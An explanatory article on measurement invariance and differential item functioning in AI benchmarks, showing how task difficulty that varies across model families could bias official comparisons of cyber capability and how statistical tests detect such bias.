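# Measurement invariance and differential item functioning across AI model families

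## What does it mean for a task to measure the same capability in different models?

A test has measurement invariance when any two test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whatever group they come from. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it breaks this condition. Both terms come from psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, where the groups are usually groups of people, such as native speakers of two languages taking the same exam. The terms also apply to AI benchmarks, where the test-takers are models and the groups are model families, which are sets of models that share a developer or a base model.

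Suppose an evaluator runs two models from different developers on the same 40 hacking tasks, and the first solves 24 while the second solves 18. To conclude that the first is the better hacker, the evaluator has to assume that neither model was luckier and that each task is as hard for the second model as for an equally capable model from the first developer. The second assumption could easily be false. If the first developer's training data included published solutions to eight of the tasks and the second developer's did not, those eight were easier for the first model for a reason that has little to do with hacking skill. They could account for the whole gap of six, and the evaluator could not tell from the totals alone.

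### The response matrix and item response theory

Checking the assumption requires a table of which model solved which task, not just total scores. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, call this table the response matrix. Each row is a model, and each column is an item, meaning a separately scored question or task. A cell can hold 1 for success, 0 for failure, or a fraction such as the success rate over several attempts. It is empty if nobody ran that model on that item. The *Data* chapter in the book's online edition lists a matrix of 8 models by 40 items for CyBench, a benchmark of hacking challenges in which the solver must capture a hidden "flag".

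In tests that require a model to act on a computer, a row of results often represents the model together with its scaffold, the software it needs to use tools and receive their results. The scaffold's search strategy and error recovery affect the score, so an ability estimate from such a row partly reflects the scaffold.

Item response theory (IRT) supplies statistical models for the matrix. Each gives every AI model a number θ, its ability, and gives every item one or more numbers of its own. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, an item has only a difficulty, b, and the chance of success is

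P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The unit of the scale is the logit, and one extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. The zero point is a convention, so only differences on the scale are meaningful. The item's curve, which plots P against θ, is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1. Under the Rasch model, all items' curves have the same shape and differ only in their position along the scale.

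The two-parameter model, which *Item Response Theory* (2021), a survey of the field, traces to the 1960s, adds a discrimination, a, that sets how steep the curve is:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

An AI model whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty solves the item 88% of the time if its discrimination is a = 2, but only 62% of the time if a = 0.5. Under the Rasch model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally, the number of solved items contains all the information about ability in the responses. If items differ in discrimination, it also matters which ones the AI model solved, and a plain percentage leaves that information out.

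These probabilities can be read more literally for AI models than for people, because a person remembers a question they have already seen. An evaluator can run a model on the same item a hundred times, each time from a fresh start and with some randomness in its output, and count the successes. *Models*, the chapter on these formulas in Stanford's textbook, treats this as an advantage over human testing. With the randomness turned off, many models give the same answer every time. The probability then has to describe variation across similar items or similar models instead of across attempts.

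### Invariance and DIF

With θ defined, the assumption about the hacking tasks has an exact form. An item is invariant if, at every level of ability,

P(success | θ, family) = P(success | θ).

An item is invariant across model families if, once a model's ability is known, its family adds no information about how it will do on the item. The curve relating ability to the probability of success is then the same for every family. This definition applies to items scored as success or failure, and is a special case of one the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993 for scores of any kind. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against evaluating AI with human tests, uses Meredith's definition and treats invariance as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

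Measurement invariance is not sufficient to show that a test measures the intended capability. All 40 tasks in a hacking test might measure how many leaked solutions a model has memorised, and measure it equally well in every model family. The test would then be invariant but would not measure hacking ability.

An item shows DIF when the equation fails, meaning that equally able models from two families have different chances of answering it correctly. Stanford's *Reliability*, which adapts the definition to AI, gives the example of a mathematics benchmark in which some items use LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas. If proprietary models handle LaTeX better because of their training data, they will do better on those items than open models that reason about mathematics just as well.

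The gap between families need not be the same for weak and strong models. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the methods, start from the logarithm of the odds of success. For a reference family they write it as aθ + d, which is the two-parameter formula with d = −ab. A second family gets its own slope and its own starting point, (a + γ)θ + d + δ. Subtracting one from the other gives the second family's advantage on the item at ability θ:

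δ + γθ.

If γ is zero and δ is not, the DIF is uniform, meaning the item is easier or harder for the second family by the same number of logits at every ability. The difference in percentage points still depends on ability. A one-logit disadvantage lowers a model's chance of success from 50% to 27%, but lowers a much stronger model's chance only from 95% to 88%. An item with substantial uniform DIF can therefore look nearly fair when it is easy for all the models in the comparison.

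If γ is not zero, the DIF is non-uniform, meaning that the size of the gap between the families depends on ability. The Stanford chapter describes this as the case in which the item favours one family among weak models and the other among strong ones, so that the two families' curves for the item cross. Wallin and Huang are more careful, because the curves cross at θ = −δ/γ, which may lie far outside the range of abilities of interest. With δ = −1 and γ = 0.2, the second family is 1.4 logits worse off at θ = −2 and 0.6 logits worse off at θ = 2, and the curves meet only at θ = 5, so the item favours the first family throughout the range from −2 to 2. With γ = 1 instead, the curves meet at θ = 1, and the item favours the first family below that point and the second family above it.

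### Impact, or a real difference in ability

Invariance allows one family to be far better than another. Psychometricians use the term "impact" for a difference in success on an item that comes from a real difference in ability. The table compares impact with DIF for a single item under the Rasch model, with a difficulty of 0.5 for family A.

| Comparison | Model | Ability θ | Difficulty b for its family | Chance of success |
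|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | from family A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Impact | from family B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 38% |
| DIF | from family A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| DIF | from family B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |

In the first comparison, the item works the same way in both families, and the 24-point gap is what a good item should produce for models whose abilities differ by one logit. In the second, the models are equally able, and the 23-point gap arises because the item is one logit harder for family B.

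Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, make this distinction when comparing 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. The "ability" is a tendency to refuse. They look for requests on which models with the same overall refusal level still behave differently depending on who built them. They do not count it as DIF if one developer's models simply refuse more often overall.

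The two cases are easy to tell apart in the table because it gives the models' abilities. An evaluator sees only successes and failures, and in both comparisons the first model's odds of success are 2.7 times the second's, so one item cannot show which case it is. Adding items helps only under an assumption, as Wallin and Huang show. If every model in one family became more able, and every item became harder for that family by the same amount, the Rasch model would predict exactly the same responses. For example, if every hacking task were one logit harder for one developer's models, the response matrix would be the same as if those models were one logit less able.

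Wallin and Huang work through an example with five items. The first three behave alike in both groups, while the fourth and fifth are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for the second group. If an analyst assumes that the fifth item behaves alike in both groups and uses it to line them up, the second group's estimated average ability is 0.8 logits too high. The first three items then appear 0.8 logits harder for that group, the fourth appears 0.2 logits harder, and the fifth appears to have no DIF. This account fits the responses exactly as well as the true one. Items that an analyst assumes to behave alike in all groups, and uses to line the groups up, are called anchor items. Any claim that a particular task favours a particular model family depends on a choice of anchor items or on another assumption that lines the groups up.

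Even a correct finding of DIF does not establish that an item is unfair. Wallin and Huang treat a flagged item as a reason to inspect its content, partly because the item may draw on a second, legitimate ability that the single number θ leaves out.

### Changes in the order of difficulty

A rough check that needs no estimate of ability is to rank the tasks by success rate within each family and see whether the two rankings agree. If task 12 is harder than task 30 for the second developer's models but easier for the first developer's, something seems to be wrong with one of the tasks.

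Under the Rasch model, that inference is nearly right. Item curves all have the same shape and never cross, so an item that is harder than another for one AI model is harder for every AI model. If both families shared one set of Rasch difficulties, only chance could reverse the order of two items' difficulty. A reversal too large for chance means that either the Rasch model or invariance does not hold.

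Under the two-parameter model, the curves of different items can cross, so the order of difficulty can differ between families even without DIF. Suppose task A has a = 2 and b = 0.5, and task B has a = 0.5 and b = 2, in every family. A model at θ = 1 solves A 73% of the time and B 38% of the time, while a model at θ = −1 solves A 5% of the time and B 18% of the time. If one developer's models cluster around the higher ability and another's around the lower, the order of difficulty will be reversed between the two families solely because they differ in ability. Task A is harder for the weaker models even though its difficulty parameter, b, is lower. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021), in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*, warn against inferring the order of difficulty from the parameters when curves intersect.

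Crossing curves are common in real data. Sijtsma and van der Ark found them when 759 patients with leg disorders answered 15 yes-or-no items about climbing stairs. For most patients, statements about climbing "in a different way" consistently ranked between those about walking aids and those about difficulty, but for patients with low scores they did not. In Sijtsma and van der Ark's experience, a whole set of items rarely has a fully invariant order. A changed order between two AI families is therefore a warning, but before calling it DIF, an evaluator needs to know how far apart the families are in ability and whether the tasks differ in discrimination.

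An unchanged order of difficulty does not establish invariance either. If three tasks have difficulties of −1, 0.5 and 3 logits in one family, and the middle one is a full logit harder for a second family, it moves to 1.5 and the ranking stays the same. Distances between difficulties are more informative than ranks. The middle task is 1.5 logits above the easiest one in the first family and 2.5 in the second. Under the Rasch model, a difference in ability between the families cannot produce that change, because it would shift all the tasks together. Wallin and Huang add that such a comparison shows only that the pair of items behaves differently in the two groups, not which item is responsible.

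### What counts as a model family

Psychometricians usually group test-takers by traits defined outside the test, such as sex, first language or country. Researchers studying AI models have to choose how to define the groups, and they do it differently. Stewart and colleagues group by developer. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of whether progress in AI agents follows a single scale, sorts 66 models into eleven families mostly by developer, from OpenAI with 18 models down to Meta, xAI and LG with one each. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) group thousands of models from many owners by name into Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral/Mixtral and Phi. Those names mostly identify the base model, the general-purpose network that others adapt by further training. The two methods can put an adapted model in different families. If a start-up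 fine-tunes Llama and keeps the name, the result belongs to the start-up's family by developer and to the Llama family by base model.

Under either convention, models in one family tend to share training data, architecture and a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. They often also share post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow some instructions and refuse others. In agent tests they may share a scaffold. Any of these could make a task easier for one family, and comparing families cannot separate their effects. Zheng and Yang therefore call their families "observational" and do not treat a large gap between families on an item as evidence that the item is unfair or that family membership caused the gap.

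The bundle also changes over time, since a developer can replace the data, the tokenizer and the post-training between releases and keep the product name. Truong and Koyejo note that human populations have a known demographic structure, while the "population" of AI models is whatever set researchers chose to evaluate. An estimate that a hacking task is one logit harder for a given family describes the family members in the response matrix and may not hold for the next release.

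## Which comparisons of hazardous capability depend on invariance, and how does its failure bias them?

A report that a model completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts does not depend on invariance, because it describes only what that model did on that task. Invariance is needed when an evaluator uses task results to compare capability across families, for instance to conclude that China's best model is about as capable as the best American model was eight months earlier. Government institutes and research groups now publish such comparisons, some based on identical tasks and others on tasks that only partly overlap. Both kinds can be wrong if the tasks are harder for one family than for equally able models from another.

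### Official estimates

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. V4 Pro is an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, so anyone can download and run it. The center fitted the Rasch model (also called the one-parameter logistic model) to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. The formula gives each task a single difficulty and has no term for the developer. The analysis therefore assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a hacking challenge is as hard for DeepSeek's models as for OpenAI's.

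CAISI chose this formula for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". Good overall prediction is weak evidence of invariance, because a formula can predict most of 35 models well and still be consistently wrong about the few from one developer. CAISI also controlled token budgets and the agent scaffold, which removes some differences between runs, but training data, tokenizers and post-training still differ between families.

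The published scale resembles chess ratings. An extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, and an extra 400 multiplies them by about ten. One logit is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. The table gives the estimates for four models and their results on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

| Model | Overall score, with 95% interval | Hacking challenges solved |
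|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 71% |
| Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 32%, imputed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 32% |

The overall score weights five domains equally: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's hacking result is "imputed", meaning the center ran the model on only some of the challenges and used the fitted formula to estimate its score on the whole set. The last two rows of the table also rest on partly different tasks, because the center had technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini on the abstract reasoning benchmark and lists no score for it there.

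The estimated lag depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. If every benchmark measured the same ability in the same way for every model family, the two sets should give similar estimates after adjusting for difficulty. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that favored its model, or trained on material similar to them. The model may also be weaker at skills that only CAISI tested. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them are not public, so selection and leaked answers are less likely to explain its estimate. Even with these precautions, the tasks may be harder for one developer's models than for equally able models from another.

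*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and the American center CAISI, gives an official estimate with a much narrower basis. By then CAISI had a separate scale for hacking, which its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) built with the same one-parameter formula. The way Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was hosted limited the tests the two institutes could run, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from one benchmark, ExploitBench. In each of the benchmark's 41 tasks, a model is given a known vulnerability in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and must build an attack that exploits it. The other models' estimates came from more tasks, covering more kinds of hacking.

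UK AISI and CAISI accordingly report a wider interval for Kimi K3. This accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that attacks on V8 are unusually hard or easy for Moonshot's models compared with other hacking tasks. The institutes also had a second test, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 (from Z.ai, another Chinese developer) and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The models rank in the same order on ExploitBench. This agreement supports the ranking but provides little evidence about the size of the gaps on the common scale.

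Comparisons without an IRT model also depend on invariance. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open and closed models with similar average success on the same 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Because every model took the same tasks, the comparison didn't need to adjust for differences in difficulty between task sets. But if those tasks were harder on average for Z.ai's models than for equally able Claude models, the comparison would match GLM-5.2 with a Claude model that is too weak and would overestimate the lag.

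GLM-5.2's match held at all four of UK AISI's difficulty levels. This is some evidence against a disadvantage confined to the easiest or hardest tasks, although only eight of the 70 tasks were at the expert level. DeepSeek V4 Pro's position was less stable, falling below Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated corporate network even though Sonnet 4.5 was not a frontier model when it was released. UK AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has few of them, and notes that a model may stall on them because it cannot sustain a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

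### Benchmarks on a common scale

Evaluators often have to compare models that did not take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a method for this from the research group Epoch AI, developed with researchers at Google DeepMind. They "stitch" benchmarks together by fitting

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item. Their data held 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing.

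Overlap in the benchmarks that models took makes up for missing scores. Suppose one model took benchmarks 1 and 2, and another took benchmarks 2 and 3. Their scores on benchmark 2 show how far apart the models are, which helps place benchmarks 1 and 3 on the same scale. This comparison is sound only if benchmark 2 is equally hard for both models' families. If a comparison runs through a chain of several benchmarks, the errors at each link add up, though they may partly cancel. In practice, the method fits all the scores at once and excludes models scored on three or fewer benchmarks.

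Ho and colleagues use average scores because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. This lets them cover far more benchmarks, but it hides DIF on individual questions. If half the questions in a benchmark favour one family and half another, the average may look normal. They also point out that the weighting becomes somewhat arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any data.

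Some differences between families are large enough to show up even in averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the developers optimise for different skills. Whatever the cause, this method would give a Claude model too high a general score if most of its results were on coding, and too low a score if most were on images.

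Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of the index, which estimates the same three quantities with Bayesian statistics and reports 90% intervals. It makes no assumption about how capability or difficulty relates to a model's developer, so each benchmark has a single difficulty for all developers. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the intervals describe other models' positions relative to those two. If the benchmarks understate the capability of either one for reasons specific to its family, the whole scale stretches or shrinks.

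Epoch AI also has an index for hacking alone, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Researchers first fit the general data together with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. They then hold each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimate each model's capability from its cyber scores only. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open-weight model by this measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the same figure in October.

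Many of the underlying scores come from developers, who test in different ways. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) drew on about fifteen benchmarks for the first version of the cyber index. OpenAI had run 34 of the 40 environments in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications. On its own set of hacking challenges, OpenAI counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked, while most of the other benchmarks were scored on single attempts. A generous scoring rule causes bias when it applies to one developer's models and not to another's. If it applies to every model on a benchmark, it does no harm because it only makes the benchmark look easier.

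A benchmark run on only one developer's models can rank those models, but it cannot help compare them with other developers' models, because its difficulty is known only relative to the models tested. Comparisons between developers therefore depend on the benchmarks they share. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. That interval is already wide, and it does not separately account for benchmarks that are easier for Anthropic's models than for others of equal ability.

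### The error from a bad link

The bias is easiest to calculate when an evaluator fits the Rasch model separately to two families and then joins the scales, a step called linking. Each scale has its own zero, and tasks that both families took can serve as anchor items.

Suppose four anchors have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 on family A's scale and −2, −1, 0 and 1 on family B's. Every anchor is one logit lower on scale B, so the two zeros are one logit apart. Mean-difference linking finds this constant by subtracting the average difficulty on scale B from the average on scale A:

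0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0.

The evaluator then adds 1.0 to every ability on scale B. A family B model at 0.8 on its own scale belongs at 1.8 on scale A.

Suppose that the last anchor is two logits harder for family B than for equally able models from family A, perhaps because family A's training data included a published solution. The anchor's difficulty on scale B rises from 1 to 3, which raises the average there from −0.5 to 0. The linking constant falls to 0.5, so the model that should be at 1.8 is placed at 1.3. Every other family B model is also placed half a logit too low, even if it never attempted the faulty anchor.

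The general result follows in two lines. Let K be the correct constant, and let d be the amount by which an anchor is harder for family B than for family A at equal ability. The anchor's difficulty on scale B is its difficulty on scale A, minus K, plus d. Averaging over the anchors and subtracting gives

estimated constant = K − average d.

The error is therefore the average DIF of the anchors with its sign reversed. In the example, the average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 0.5, so the error is −0.5. Choosing a different zero for scale B would not remove the error, because the constant and the abilities would change by opposite amounts.

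On a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds, half a logit is about 87 points, three times the ± 28 points that CAISI reports for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A moderate amount of DIF could therefore matter more than the uncertainty in the published interval. This example is hypothetical; nobody has shown an error of this size in CAISI's estimate, and CAISI fitted all 35 models together instead of linking two separate scales.

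An error of 87 points in DeepSeek V4 Pro's score would leave it below Opus 4.6 but change its estimated lag. If the score were 87 points too low, the corrected score would be 887, still well below Opus 4.6's 999. If it were 87 points too high, the corrected score of 713 would put DeepSeek V4 Pro below GPT-5.4 mini instead of above it, although those two models' intervals already overlap. According to the center, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, while Opus 4.6, which was two months old, scored 199 points higher. That is a gain of about 33 points a month over six months, so an 87-point error would shift the estimated lag by between two and three months.

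Fitting all the models together does not remove this bias. When two families share one set of difficulties, each task's estimate falls between its difficulties for the two families, closer to the one for the family with more models. Suppose every model takes every task, the tasks are on average half a logit harder for family B, and family B supplies a tenth of the models. If all the responses carry similar weight, family B's models come out about 0.45 logits too low and family A's about 0.05 too high, so the gap between the families is still wrong by half a logit.

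### Models run on a subset of tasks

The same thing happens when an evaluator already has the difficulties and tests a new model on some of the tasks. Under the Rasch model, the ability estimate is the value at which the expected number of successes equals the observed number. If task j is harder for the new model's family by dⱼ logits, then for small shifts

estimated ability ≈ true ability − Σ wⱼdⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)

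and Pⱼ is the model's chance of solving the task. The fraction is a weighted average of the family's shifts on the tasks that the model took. A task that the model solves half the time has about five times the weight of one that it solves 95% of the time.

Suppose that 20 of 100 otherwise equally difficult tasks are one logit harder for one model family. A model from that family has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 80 tasks and a 27% chance of solving each of these 20, so its expected score on the full set is 45%. If the evaluator runs only 20 tasks and half of them happen to come from the harder group, the expected score is 38% and the ability estimate is almost half a logit too low. Using that estimate to predict the model's score on all 100 tasks also gives 38%, which is seven percentage points too low.

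DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking challenges is a prediction of this general kind. CAISI does not state how many challenges the model attempted or how the center chose them. A random subset would have the same average shift as the full set, apart from chance variation. A subset that depends on which runs finished, or on which tasks the model did not refuse, could have quite a different average shift. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook advises that methods for filling gaps in a response matrix should account for why the results are missing.

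A shift confined to hacking tasks affects an overall score less, because hacking is one of five equally weighted domains. If all five were equally informative about a model's ability, a one-logit disadvantage on hacking tasks would lower the overall estimate by a fifth of a logit, or about 35 points. For DeepSeek V4 Pro they are not, because it solved 96% to 97% of the mathematics problems, and tasks that a model almost always solves have little weight in the formula above. Its harder domains, including hacking, therefore count for more than their nominal share.

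Kimi K3's overall cyber estimate comes only from ExploitBench, so any average shift on V8 tasks goes entirely into the estimate. A half-logit disadvantage specific to these tasks would lower Kimi K3's cyber score by about 87 points. A model with results from several kinds of hacking would lose less, because its other results would dilute the shift.

Epoch AI's cyber index can have the same error at the level of whole benchmarks. Epoch holds the benchmarks' difficulties fixed while it re-estimates a model's capability, so the model's average shift on the benchmarks it was tested on passes into its score. This average is weighted differently because Epoch minimises squared errors instead of matching the number of successes. Steep benchmarks on which the model scores near 50% have the most influence. A model needs results on only two benchmarks in a domain to receive a domain score, so one benchmark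 that suits its family can dominate the estimate.

### When shifts cancel

Only the average enters these formulas, so DIF in opposite directions can cancel. If the last of the four anchors is still two logits harder for family B, but the first is now two logits easier, the difficulties on scale B become −4, −1, 0 and 3. Their average is −0.5, which gives the correct linking constant of 1.0. The comparison between the families is therefore still correct, even though two of the four anchors have large DIF.

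This result holds for the full set of anchors, weighted equally. If an evaluator drops the first anchor to save money, the error returns and is larger than before, because the remaining three have an average shift of two thirds of a logit. Unequal weights can also keep the shifts from cancelling. Suppose a model takes two tasks, and would normally solve the first half the time and the second 95% of the time. If the first is one logit harder for its family and the second one logit easier, the average shift is zero, but the ability estimate is still about two thirds of a logit too low because the second task has too little weight to offset the first.

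Shifts that are unrelated to each other tend to cancel over many tasks. If the shifts average zero across all possible tasks and typically differ from zero by one logit, their average over 41 randomly chosen tasks will typically be off by about 0.16 logits, or 27 points. Over 285 tasks, it will typically be off by about 10 points. A long test therefore gives good protection against bias from a few solutions that happened to be in one developer's training data.

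Shifts in task difficulty that share a cause do not average out. All 41 ExploitBench tasks concern V8, so every one of them could be easier for a model family trained on a lot of V8 code. All 285 CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges come from one teaching platform, pwn.challenge, and a developer with more material from that platform might have an advantage on many of them. If such a cause shifts every task by half a logit, the error is 87 points whether the test has 41 tasks or 4,000.

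Agreement between different tests is more reassuring than test length alone. CAISI and UK AISI used different sets of hacking tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, so a quirk of one institute's tasks is unlikely to explain the result. But this agreement would not reveal a disadvantage that affects GLM-5.2 on both sets.

### The identification limit

Wallin and Huang's point that a uniform disadvantage looks exactly like lower ability follows directly from the Rasch formula. If each task is c logits harder for one family, a model from that family succeeds with probability

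σ(θ − (b + c)) = σ((θ − c) − b).

The right side is the formula for a model that is c logits less able and faces the ordinary tasks. The two-parameter model has the same ambiguity. More tasks or more attempts would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not reduce the bias.

Epoch's method has a related but harmless ambiguity. Ho and colleagues note that adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves their predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. Because each benchmark has a single difficulty for all families, this choice only sets the scale's zero point and doesn't affect the distances between models.

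If a benchmark's difficulty can differ between model families, each family's scale has its own arbitrary zero point. One zero point can be chosen freely, but the others determine how far apart the families are. Setting WinoGrande to zero in every family would assume that it is equally hard for all of them. Epoch AI says the current version of the index makes all benchmark difficulties add up to zero. Doing that separately in each family would assume that each family's advantages and disadvantages cancel out across the benchmarks. Either assumption might be reasonable, but the scores could not confirm it.

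The limit also applies when the families share only some tasks. If every shared task is harder for family B by the same amount, the error cannot be detected from tasks that only family B took, because their difficulties are known only relative to family B's models.

Ordinary testing can create disadvantages of this kind. UK AISI writes that its setup probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it did not search for the prompts and settings that work best for them. If better settings would help about equally on every task, the existing results look exactly like those of slightly weaker models. The underestimate is a bias if the comparison is meant to show what a determined attacker could achieve, but not if it is meant to show how the models perform under a standard setup.

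CAISI found a measurable case outside hacking when it ran GLM-5.2 on mathematics benchmarks with and without a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt. Having both results let CAISI attribute the difference to the prompt, but an evaluator who had only the lower scores could easily have concluded that the model was worse at mathematics.

Even without such an experiment, an evaluator can calculate how large a hidden disadvantage would have to be to overturn a conclusion. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 460 points below GPT-5.5, or about 2.6 logits. If the two models were equally able, the hidden disadvantage would have to lower DeepSeek's expected success rate from 50% to about 7%, on average across the test. That seems unlikely without a serious fault in the setup. Explaining the 199-point gap to Opus 4.6 would require a drop from 50% to 24%, which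 is still large but easier to imagine. A change from 50% to 43% would be enough to explain the 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini.

An evaluator needs information from outside the response matrix to estimate a family's disadvantage rather than only bound it. A second run with a different prompt or scaffold can provide some of this information, and so can anchor items that the evaluator has good reason to trust. Statistical tests of DIF usually start from such items.

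## How is differential item functioning tested?

To test an item for DIF, an analyst matches models from different families on ability and checks whether the matched models do equally well on that item. The oldest tests match on the total score, and newer ones estimate ability with an IRT model.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel published their test in 1959 for biostatistics, and Holland and Thayer adapted it to exam questions in the 1980s. The analyst calls one model family the reference family and the other, which the item might disadvantage, the focal family. The analyst then sorts all the models into bands by total score and counts how many from each family solved the item in each band.

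Suppose there are three bands, each with 40 models from family A (the reference) and 40 from family B.

| Score band | A solved | A failed | B solved | B failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Middle | 20 | 20 | 12 | 28 | 2.3 |
| High | 30 | 10 | 22 | 18 | 2.5 |

In every band, the odds of success are more than twice as high in family A. The pooled odds ratio combines the bands, with N as the number of models in each:

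α = Σ(A solved × B failed / N) / Σ(A failed × B solved / N)

= (4.375 + 7 + 6.75) / (1.875 + 3 + 2.75) ≈ 2.4.

Its natural logarithm is 0.87, so the item is about 0.87 logits harder for models from family B than for equally able models from family A. The standard error is about 0.29, which gives a 95% interval from 0.29 to 1.44 logits.

The significance test uses the counts. If family made no difference within a band, family A's models would solve the item 49.5 times on average, but they solved it 60 times. The Mantel–Haenszel statistic compares this excess with the variation expected from chance. Here it is 8.0, and a value at least this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 200 tests.

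Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American nonprofit that develops exams, converts the odds ratio to its own "delta" scale:

Δ = −2.35 ln α.

In the example, Δ is about −2.0, and the minus sign means the item is harder for the focal family. Testing programmes then sort items into three categories. *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics, gives the full rule. An item is in category A, for no DIF, if the absolute value of Δ is less than 1 or Δ does not differ significantly from zero. It is in category C, for strong DIF, if the absolute value of Δ is greater than 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. All other items are in category B, which many analysts call "moderate".

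The example item meets the first condition for category C but not the second. The standard error on the delta scale is 2.35 × 0.29, or about 0.69, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 1, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64. The item is therefore rated moderate, even with 240 models and an estimate twice the lower cut-off. With the same success rates, it would be in category A with 100 models and in category C with 300.

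The letter therefore reflects the amount of data as well as the size of the DIF. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. Some analysts drop the significance condition. For example, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) list the cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 without it in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*. Under their version, the example item has large DIF.

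Wallin and Huang point out that matching on the total score works under the Rasch model but not when items differ in discrimination. In that case, two families with different average abilities can appear to differ on an item that has no DIF. Wide score bands cause a similar error if one family's models are mostly near the top of each band and the other's are near the bottom.

A related method, SIBTEST, averages the difference in success rates across score levels instead of pooling odds ratios. It can also test several items together as a bundle. An evaluator could bundle all the hacking tasks that involve the same software, because each task's shift might be too small to detect alone.

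### Logistic regression

The pooled odds ratio can miss DIF that changes direction. Suppose family A's models solve another item 14, 20 and 26 times in the three bands, and family B's solve it 8, 20 and 32 times. Family A's odds are 2.2 times as high as family B's in the low band, equal in the middle band and less than half as high in the top band. The pooled odds ratio is exactly 1, so the Mantel–Haenszel test detects no DIF. Stata's *Introduction to differential item functioning* describes the Mantel–Haenszel test as formally a test of uniform DIF, although it can sometimes detect non-uniform DIF.

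Swaminathan and Rogers proposed a more flexible test in 1990. It uses the formula

log odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × family + β₃ × score × family,

where family is 0 for the reference family and 1 for the focal family. The coefficient β₁ shows how success rises with the total score. If β₃ is zero, β₂ is the focal family's advantage or disadvantage at every score. If β₃ is not zero, the gap between the families changes with the score.

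The analyst fits the formula three times, first with the score alone, then with the family term added, and finally with both family terms. If the second version fits significantly better than the first, the item shows uniform DIF. If the third fits significantly better than the second, the DIF is non-uniform. Comparing the third with the first tests for either kind. The order matters because once β₃ is in the formula, β₂ describes the gap only at a score of zero.
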